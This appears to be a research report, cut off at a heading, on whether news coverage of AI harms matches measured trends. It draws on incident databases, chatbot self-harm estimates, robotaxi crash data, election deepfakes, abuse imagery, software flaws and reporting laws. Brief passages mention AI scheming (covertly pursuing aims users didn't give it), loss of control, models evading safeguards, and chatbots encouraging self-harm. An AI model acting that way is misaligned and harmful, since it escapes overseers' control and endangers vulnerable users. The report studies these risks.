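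Faster progress doesn't by itself mean that today's models are dangerous either. METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its estimate of a twofold speed-up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A headline reporting only one of these judgements would have misled readers about the other.

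Harm also has not risen in step with capability so far. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Stewart (2026) cited data indicating that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Claude Fable 5 was released in June, although the best models had kept improving. Four months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

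## Checking coverage against AI incident databases

Test scores can't show how much harm AI has done, so people who want to check the headlines often turn to counts of AI incidents. This comparison is largely circular because contributors and software compile the main incident databases from the news. A rise in both alarming stories and recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that the press was right.

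If journalists became three times as likely to report each harmful event, the number of stories and the number of recorded events could both triple even though the amount of harm had not changed.

Using several databases doesn't help much. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues think the news sources behind the OECD's monitor probably overlap substantially with those of the AI Incident Database. If the databases agree that incidents are rising, that may be because they all draw on the same newspapers.

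### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where shared records of accidents have helped make flying safer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) states that the database is meant to make similar incidents less likely to recur. In the database, an incident is an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

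Anyone can submit a report to the database, which had received 5,866 submissions by the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most were news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching for incidents systematically.

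Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident and whether the database already has it. In the AI Incident Database's editors' guide, a report is evidence and an incident is the database's account of an event. A later article about the same event therefore usually joins the existing entry, whereas the OECD's monitor often starts a new one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

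In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and found that four named people had submitted about half of them. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, had submitted 23 per cent. Because a few people submit so many of the incidents, the trend could change if one of them took a long break or became interested in something else. *The Guardian* was the most common source, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

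### Reading the growth figures

Booth reported that incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The database numbers its entries in order, so more recent growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gave the numbers for August to October 2025 as 1153 to 1253, and later editions (Atherton, February 2026; Atherton, August 2026) took the numbering to 1618. The table's figure for February to April 2026 comes from the gap in numbering between those two later editions.

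| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

New entries rose by 47 per cent in nine months, with nearly all of the increase in the last three. These figures count entries by the date editors added them, not the date of the incident, so some of the jump in summer 2026 could be a backlog of earlier incidents. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2022.

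Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Atherton also said that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that contributors submit only some of those. Both statements can be true, because a database that misses most of the harm can still overstate the harm's growth if the share it misses is shrinking.

The database's unusually low count for 2022, the starting year, also exaggerates later growth. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute the low count to limits in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose these limits reduced the 2022 count from 100 incidents to 70, and the 2024 count was 150. The count would appear to have more than doubled, but with consistent data collection it would have risen by half.

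The eightfold rise that Booth reports in malicious use of AI also starts in 2022. Low intake that year probably doesn't explain most of the rise. For a true doubling to look like an eightfold rise, the database would have had to miss three-quarters of the reports it would normally have added in 2022. A forecaster estimating a growth rate should still start from 2023 or later, or average several early years.

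### What never reaches the database

Two hypothetical harms show how the filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel work. In one, a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian in San Francisco. In the other, an AI agent at a small company in Indonesia puts minor errors into thousands of customers' bills.

Before a database can record an AI incident, someone has to attribute the harm to AI. A computer was clearly driving the taxi, but the wrong bills look like ordinary clerical mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that AI agents often fail without crashing, by producing plausible but wrong results. Even among recorded incidents since 2023, more than a third involve an unknown AI developer, Booth reported. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, news stories name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammers used.

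Disclosure also affects which incidents become known. The taxi crash has witnesses, and the taxi's operator must report it to the state, whereas the Indonesian company can correct the bills quietly to protect its reputation. Companies seldom volunteer information even after an incident has become public. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database has tried to record responses from the organisations involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had a response.

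A contributor then has to notice the report, a stage Mengesha and colleagues call capture. The crash would be in *The Guardian* within hours. The billing errors might appear in an Indonesian-language newspaper, if at all, where few contributors would see them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that reliance on news favours incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story or cause measurable harm such as a death, and that databases are therefore likely to miss many cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its users didn't give it. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because the early warnings may well be technical failures that hurt nobody.

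Finally, the report has to fit the database's scope. The crash has a date, a place and a victim, but the billing errors accumulated over months, and an editor might struggle to define them as an event. Harm to workers is often similarly hard to define. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) classified only 57 of the 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database in August 2024 as related to labour. Those 57 included biased hiring software and injuries in warehouses, so they were not a count of lost jobs. In the OECD's monitor, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in the arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. This does not necessarily mean that actors and screenwriters are more exposed to AI than call-centre staff, because their disputes also appeal more to the press.

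### Chatbots and self-harm: a worked example

A database count can mislead even about a harm that gets a lot of coverage. Mengesha and colleagues considered conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of the 2025 entries, six are about individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three are about safety tests in which researchers elicited harmful answers, and three are about the problem in general. Entries about individual cases therefore tripled, while total matching entries rose sixfold.

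Another count used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the entries described. The total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the general entries accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and publishing that statistic made recorded harm appear to rise sharply.

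To estimate the real change, the researchers combined several public figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, and assuming that 18 per cent of users were American, gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
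2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every chatbot and every week gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers read the results as about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October, after an update.
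4. Multiplying the conversations in each month by the share of undesirable answers gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

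On these estimates, someone who relied on the entries would have correctly concluded that total harm was growing, but would have overestimated the growth. They would probably also have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

The fall in the harm rate depends entirely on the third step. The researchers assumed a constant 60 per cent for the first 19 months, so all the improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and its update. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and it published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes. It also chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Chatbots probably do better in ordinary conversations, in which case 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. The ratio between the two years would still be accurate if the error was about the same size in both.

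Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies is riskier. Google had published no comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. An average across companies would mostly reflect ChatGPT, so it could improve even if things got worse for teenagers on Character.AI.

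Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the numbers of conversations. It gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", in which use grows while the harm rate falls, and 9.8 per cent to "escalating", in which both grow. The remaining 31.6 per cent was "unclassifiable" because the trends were too weak or uncertain. The error factors were rough judgements, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, but a falling harm rate still received about six times the weight of a rising one.

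The yearly totals also don't show an estimated decline in the second half of 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to well over 100,000 by July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December 2025. If those estimates are roughly right, the problem peaked in mid-2025 and then shrank quickly, even though the total for the year was higher than in 2024. Stories about suicides and the resulting lawsuits continued into 2026.

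Someone who cares mainly about deaths could object that this comparison is unfair to the database, whose entries mostly record tragedies. There was only one entry in 2025 for roughly every 330,000 estimated harmful conversations. Deaths may have risen faster than bad answers, particularly if they follow long, intense conversations, in which older models' safeguards tended to weaken. Nobody has a count of such deaths that could confirm this. The estimates show that the entries are a poor guide to how chatbots usually respond, though the entries may still represent the deaths accurately.

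### New harms and familiar ones

In the chatbot case, the count seems to have grown faster than the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the opposite is true of AI incidents in general, and that under-reporting grows as AI becomes routine and "heavily dominates" the inflation caused by public attention.

Its incident index, published in July 2026, averages four measures: entries on generative or advanced AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, safety disclosures from OpenAI, and safety disclosures from Anthropic. Its usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that AI models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by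 about 80 per cent.

The result doesn't depend on any one measure, since leaving out each in turn still gave a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent. But the series has only three yearly figures, and the incident index mixes actual harm with allegations and with attempts that companies blocked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges these weaknesses and treats the fall as a tentative sign that AI is becoming more reliable.

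The suspected under-reporting weakens that conclusion. If the database missed a growing share of incidents, part of the apparent improvement is not real. The company disclosures may be biased in the other direction, because firms that spend more on detection find more violations.

Whether under-reporting could explain why recorded incidents grew more slowly than AI use depends on how use is measured. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period, while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold. For under-reporting to explain that whole difference, the chance of an incident reaching the database would have to have fallen by more than nine-tenths in two years, which is hard to believe at a time of intense interest in AI. But most of the incidents involve consumers, so business spending is a poor measure of exposure. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about sixfold between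 January 2024 and December 2025. To explain that smaller difference, the chance of an incident being recorded would need to have fallen by two-thirds, which is more plausible.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* doesn't measure under-reporting directly, and the database shows little sign that journalists are losing interest in the incidents they cover. Ledford's copy from August 2024 averaged 4.9 reports per incident, and the later copy that Mengesha and colleagues used averaged 4.8 (6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents). This is only weak evidence against under-reporting, because the average leaves out incidents that no journalist covered.

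The two biases probably affect different harms. Attention inflates the count of new harms, as with chatbots and suicide in 2025, and familiarity lowers it later. Chen and colleagues found that reports of accidents involving robots were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then declined significantly. They interpreted this as a change in what interested journalists. Booth reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving people's relationships with chatbots rose. Misinformation and discrimination may really have declined, but editors may also have decided that readers had seen enough such stories.

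Forecasters can use this pattern to roughly correct the counts. A harm that has been in the news for only a year or two is probably growing more slowly than its incident count. For a harm that has been familiar for years, a flat or falling count is poor evidence that it has stopped growing. The total for all AI incidents is the least useful number in the database because it mixes new and familiar harms in proportions that change every year.

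A count also gives every incident the same weight. In a well-known case from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes cases like these as signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, even as the rate of incidents falls. They may be, but the worst of 400 incidents will usually be worse than the worst of 100 even if nothing else has changed. A single entry can also cover many harmful outputs. By one estimate that Booth cites, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025, and a database could record the whole episode as one incident.

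### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are most useful for discovering new kinds of harm. The first well-documented case of a chatbot feeding someone's delusions shows that this can happen, regardless of what share of cases the press covers. A forecaster who had thought such a harm nearly impossible should change that view considerably after one solid case, and much less after the tenth. A database entry is still only an allegation, so the reports behind it are worth reading.

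Mengesha and colleagues also use the incidents recorded in the databases as a minimum for the real amount of harm. Duplicates and false allegations can make the recorded number too high, but the researchers think that under-reporting is usually severe enough for the minimum to hold. Its usefulness depends on the harm. A minimum of 12 is almost useless when the true number of harmful conversations is 4 million. Deaths caused by driverless taxis in the United States are rare and almost certain to make the news, so the recorded number is probably close to the true one.

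For many harms, nobody can yet estimate more than the minimum number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and to deepfake scams, but couldn't classify the trend in either. Attackers don't announce how often they use AI, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Forecasters have to treat the trend in such cases as unknown, even if the number of database entries is rising.

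Reports of individual incidents can reveal changes in exposure that are not visible in a count. Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports in the AI Incident Database for signs of where companies were operating. They picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and the 2023 accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. These events helped show when the number of cars on the road had changed, which they could not have learned as well from monthly counts of between zero and four incidents. This wasn't a blind test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history.

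Cases also show how institutions react. Richards and colleagues found that incidents involving large technology companies often drew few formal responses, even though it was clear who was responsible. Deepfake incidents with no known developer seemed to create the greatest demand for new laws. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used 1,901 incidents to examine whether companies that file reports with the American financial regulator had disclosed the relevant type of risk. It warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so the share of undisclosed risks could differ for companies that get less coverage. Even without a complete list of incidents, an investor can check whether a particular company warned about a risk before or after it caused an incident.

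## Checking single risks against records kept outside the press

Most of the gaps in incident databases come from the news, so a fairer test of coverage needs figures that someone would have collected without it. Such figures exist for a few AI risks. American regulators collect reports of self-driving car crashes, researchers reviewed the 2024 elections for deepfakes, child protection organisations count abusive images, and security firms log software flaws. None of these records is complete, and a change in the rules can affect them as easily as a change in the danger. But their errors mostly have different causes from those in news coverage, so agreement between the two is some evidence that coverage tracks the risk.

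### Self-driving cars

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes that cause injury or certain property damage if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues took the yearly crash totals and estimated the miles driven from figures published by an industry association and Waymo, the largest operator.

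| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Meanwhile, self-driving cars have made up a shrinking share of the AI harms in the news, according to the OECD. The number of crashes did not fall, though the cars did become safer. The shrinking share probably matched the improvement in safety only by luck, since growing coverage of other themes can also reduce it.

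The mileage is an estimate, but its growth looks about right. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts Waymo's driving in its three main cities at about 39 million driverless miles in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues' running total for Waymo implies about 120 million for 2025, roughly three times as many.

A change in the reporting rules is a bigger problem. On 16 June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, such as those in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car and did less than $1,000 of damage. It also mostly stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, roughly 740 more than the 2025 total. Even if 60 per cent of the year's driving came after the change, the new rules would have had to remove about 70 per cent of the reports from that period to explain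 the whole fall. That would be a drastic cut, but it is possible, since Teoh and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the records from mid-2021 to 2024 were redundant. The rate probably fell, but the figure of two-fifths is unreliable.

Raw counts can also make self-driving cars look far more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues removed redundant records, incidents that weren't really crashes (such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park), and those that happened off public roads or under human control. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22 per cent.

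Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for a comparison with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the study, reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is roughly 1.3 per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4 that human drivers had in the same places. Comparing the raw federal figure of 9.4 with police records would instead have suggested that self-driving cars crashed more than twice as often as people.

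That result has limits because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study and often travel empty, which lowers the chance that a crash injures anyone. Waymo's own analysis, which covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer, but the close match is weaker evidence than it appears because both analyses used Waymo's mileage and the same federal crash reports.

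The federal record isn't entirely separate from the press either. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the reporting rules, lists news stories among the ways a company can learn of a crash that it must then report. NHTSA also reads news stories to check that companies haven't left anything out. This matters little for driverless cars, whose sensors register most collisions, but more for driver-assistance systems in private cars, where the manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner mentions it.

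Single crashes have affected public opinion much more than crash totals. Teoh and colleagues conclude that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. Yet although the federal data contained no fatal crashes for their study period, they assumed that none were missing because journalists would have covered them.

Crash reports omit dangers that haven't yet caused a collision. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

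NHTSA expects about 5,425 self-driving crash reports a year, more than five times the 2025 total, and that larger number may soon appear in headlines. At the 2025 rate of reports per mile, it would take about a billion miles of driving to produce that many. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles in total by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), and by the spring it was driving about 50 million every three months. NHTSA has declined to require companies to report mileage because it designed the reporting system to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Unless other companies publish their mileage, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a jump in reports comes from more driving or worse driving.

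Coverage was also a poor guide to timing, because recorded incidents only weakly matched California's monthly collision counts. Nor could coverage be used to judge the size of the risk.

### Election deepfakes

Worry about AI and elections peaked in 2024, when dozens of countries held elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press.

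Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting. This early case seemed to confirm the fear, but PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A forecaster might reasonably have expected hundreds of imitations by November, since the man who made the recording told reporters that it had taken him 20 minutes and cost $1.

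The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, tracked AI interference in elections during the year. Before the British general election, TechInformed reported that the institute had found such interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute then confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the European elections. The American campaign had far more, though the institute called the volume "still relatively moderate" in a report reviewed by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. DIGIT reported that the institute found no measurable effect on the American result.

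The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that deepfakes had a small effect because influencers and politicians spread far more misleading material by ordinary means, and because the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. Half weren't deceptive. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, so AI had added little to what someone determined to deceive could already do.

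This audit is a good check on what election deepfakes were like but a poor one on how many there were. Its cases come from a magazine's list, and a fake that circulated only in private messages had little chance of getting onto it. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. Meta's figures depend less on journalists. The company said in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers rate only a tiny part of what people post, but AI's true share could be several times higher and still be small.

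The finding that deepfakes had no measurable effect on election results deserves less weight than these counts, because a deepfake that changed one vote in a thousand could decide a close election and no poll could detect it. Deepfakes may also do damage that doesn't affect the result. PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thought they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

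A quiet year also does not prove that the warnings were unreasonable when people made them. If the chance of serious disruption had been 10 per cent, heavy coverage would have been justified even though serious disruption would probably not have happened. The warnings may even have made platforms and voters more alert. But the Turing researchers feared that hype about AI threats was itself eroding trust.

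News coverage was right that campaigns would use more AI than in earlier elections. It was also right about the timing, which was easy to predict because the election dates were known. But the number of stories about deepfakes was a very poor guide to the number of deepfakes. Reported cases of AI misinformation fell in 2025, but that year had fewer major elections and image and voice tools kept improving, so the drop is weak evidence about the next year with many major elections.

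### Sexual images of children

American law requires online companies to report any sexual images of children they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, but doesn't require them to look for such images. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Reports grew more than 200-fold in two years, but these totals alone don't show that AI-made abuse grew as much.

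Most of the last jump came from Amazon's reports of abusive images in data it had gathered to train AI models. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. They concerned images that might have gone into a model rather than images a model had produced.

By contrast, NCMEC's total for all kinds of report fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the decline came from a new option that let companies combine many reports about one viral image. Companies could also see less of what their users sent as encrypted messaging spread. Neither change means that fewer children suffered abuse.

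The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine the material themselves, provides a better check. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its confirmed reports of AI-made material rose much less, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. The two increases differ so much partly because a single report can cover a web page with many files, and partly because AI tools had only recently become good enough to make realistic video. The analysts search for material as well as responding to tips, so searching harder would raise both numbers.

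Even with these doubts, better searching alone can't explain growth from 13 videos to thousands. News coverage therefore had the direction right, but it was late. The heaviest coverage came in January 2026, in response to Grok's sexualised images of women and children, but the foundation had already found 1,286 AI-made videos in the first half of 2025. Nobody knows how much of this material people make and share privately, so the amount of coverage can't be compared with the size of the problem.

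### Software flaws

A rise in recorded software flaws can be a good sign. A flaw exists from the day a programmer writes it, and finding it gives the owner a chance to fix it before an attacker finds it. The count therefore reflects how hard people are searching at least as much as how unsafe software is.

People are now searching much harder for software flaws. Interest in AI's hacking abilities jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. In November, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributed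 most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

A constant share implies that the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers had exploited, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

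The damage may not have doubled, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or thousands. In the data that Stewart cited in October, cyber incidents had stayed flat since June, which suggests that the extra exploited flaws had not yet caused many more successful attacks. Defenders may be patching in time, or attackers may be switching to new flaws without attacking more often.

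News stories reported a surge in AI-found software flaws accurately and at the right time, but they were much too alarming as a measure of harm. A better measure would be the number of serious flaws still unpatched after, say, 30 days, because known but unfixed flaws are the most likely to help an attacker.

### A week of outages

A week of outages in November 2026 drew attention to AI, but it was unclear whether AI had anything to do with them. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press described the reaction in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies reported no evidence of a cyberattack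 or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

Clusters like this look more meaningful than they are. If outages of this size happen at random about once a week around the world, the chance of five or more in any given week is about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about one in six. If they happen only once a month, five in a week by luck is close to impossible. These odds depend on how large an outage must be to count, and people usually decide that after noticing the cluster. Reporters also look for more outages once a few are in the news, as they did with street violence in the Netherlands.

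AI probably did contribute to at least one of the five, though indirectly rather than through an attack. Organisations were rushing to patch the flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can itself break a system. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of patching.

Official statements made within days of an outage are early evidence, and organisations don't always want to explain their failures. Still, a forecaster had no good reason to raise an estimate of AI-enabled attacks that week. It would have been sensible to expect slightly more botched updates, but few of the people alarmed by the outages were worried about those.

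### Right about direction, wrong about size

The table puts the five cases together. "Size" means whether the amount of coverage gave a reasonable idea of the amount of harm.

| Case | Coverage | Record outside the press | Direction | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Shrinking share | Reports × 1.9, reports per mile × 0.58 | Wrong for crashes, right for danger per mile | Poor | Poor |
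| Election deepfakes | Peak in 2024 | A few dozen confirmed viral cases in Europe, more in the US | Right | Good | Far too high |
| Sexual images of children | Rising, with a surge in January 2026 | AI-made videos up from 13 to 3,440 | Right | Late | Unknown |
| Software flaws | Rising | Recorded flaws more than doubled, exploited share steady | Right for flaws, unclear for damage | Good | Too high |
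| November outages | One-week surge | No attack found, one outage blamed on patching | Wrong about attacks | No trend to time | Too high |

Coverage moved in the right direction in three of the five cases, which matches the 60 per cent estimate from earlier public problems. Five cases are too few to confirm that estimate, particularly as these risks have unusually good records. Coverage failed more consistently on size, since a reader could not have worked out the amount of harm from the amount of coverage in any of the five cases.

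The three successes each involved a new capability that was spreading from almost nothing, so the number of cases was almost certain to rise. Self-driving cars are a more mature technology, and the press missed that they were becoming safer per mile even as the number of crashes rose. A forecaster should trust coverage more as a sign that a new kind of misuse has begun than as a sign that an established risk is growing or shrinking.

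### What the new reporting laws will add

Few AI risks have records as good as those for self-driving cars. New laws in California, New York and the European Union will fill a few of the gaps. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. The reports cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

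Companies would have to report almost nothing in the five cases under the two American laws. A robotaxi crash, a faked speech and a botched software update all fall outside them, and so would most of the chatbot-related deaths that have led to lawsuits. The laws are more useful for loss of control, where there is otherwise almost nothing to check the news against. If a company's model evaded its safeguards in a way that met the legal definition, the company would have to tell the state, even if no journalist found out.

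The public might not see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state's emergency services office will send the legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The summary may show how many incidents there were, but not which company's model was involved or exactly what it did.

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Those that supply or use AI in areas the Act classes as high-risk must report serious incidents to national authorities. For the most powerful general-purpose models, only the suppliers must report serious incidents, and they report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine these reports or make them public. They also argue that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

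None of these laws will produce a rate of incidents per conversation or task, because they don't require companies to publish how much people use their systems. Near misses will mostly stay private too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the American rules on cyberattacks against listed companies. For lesser ones, it proposes a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation, and a shared database for insurers. A voluntary database would collect more near misses, but its totals would depend on how willing people were to report, so it would be better for learning how systems fail than for measuring a trend.

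The first official figures will be easy to misread. If California's summary for 2027 lists four incidents, newspapers may report a rise from zero, although nobody published a count before. A summary with no incidents would be weak reassurance, because if reportable incidents happened at random once a year on average, more than a third of years would have none.

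## Checking coverage against expert surveys

Test scores and accident reports cannot give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Expert surveys do provide estimates, but these are judgements made by people who read the news. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asked the same questions before and after the first large surge in news coverage of extinction risk, in spring 2023, so a forecaster can check whether expert opinion changed with the coverage.

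### Who the surveys ask

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

The survey defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will exist, then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answers one of several versions of a more direct question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

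In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated risks to humanity and spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends its members new questions about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included economists and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists and people in industry, so they probably know more about society and less about building AI than AI Impacts' respondents.

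Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus let anyone with an account enter a prediction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says an advantage of Metaculus's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that users adjust their estimates continuously. But these sites have no fixed sample, so if a scare in the news attracts thousands of new users, the average can move without anyone changing their mind.

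### Before and after the 2023 surge

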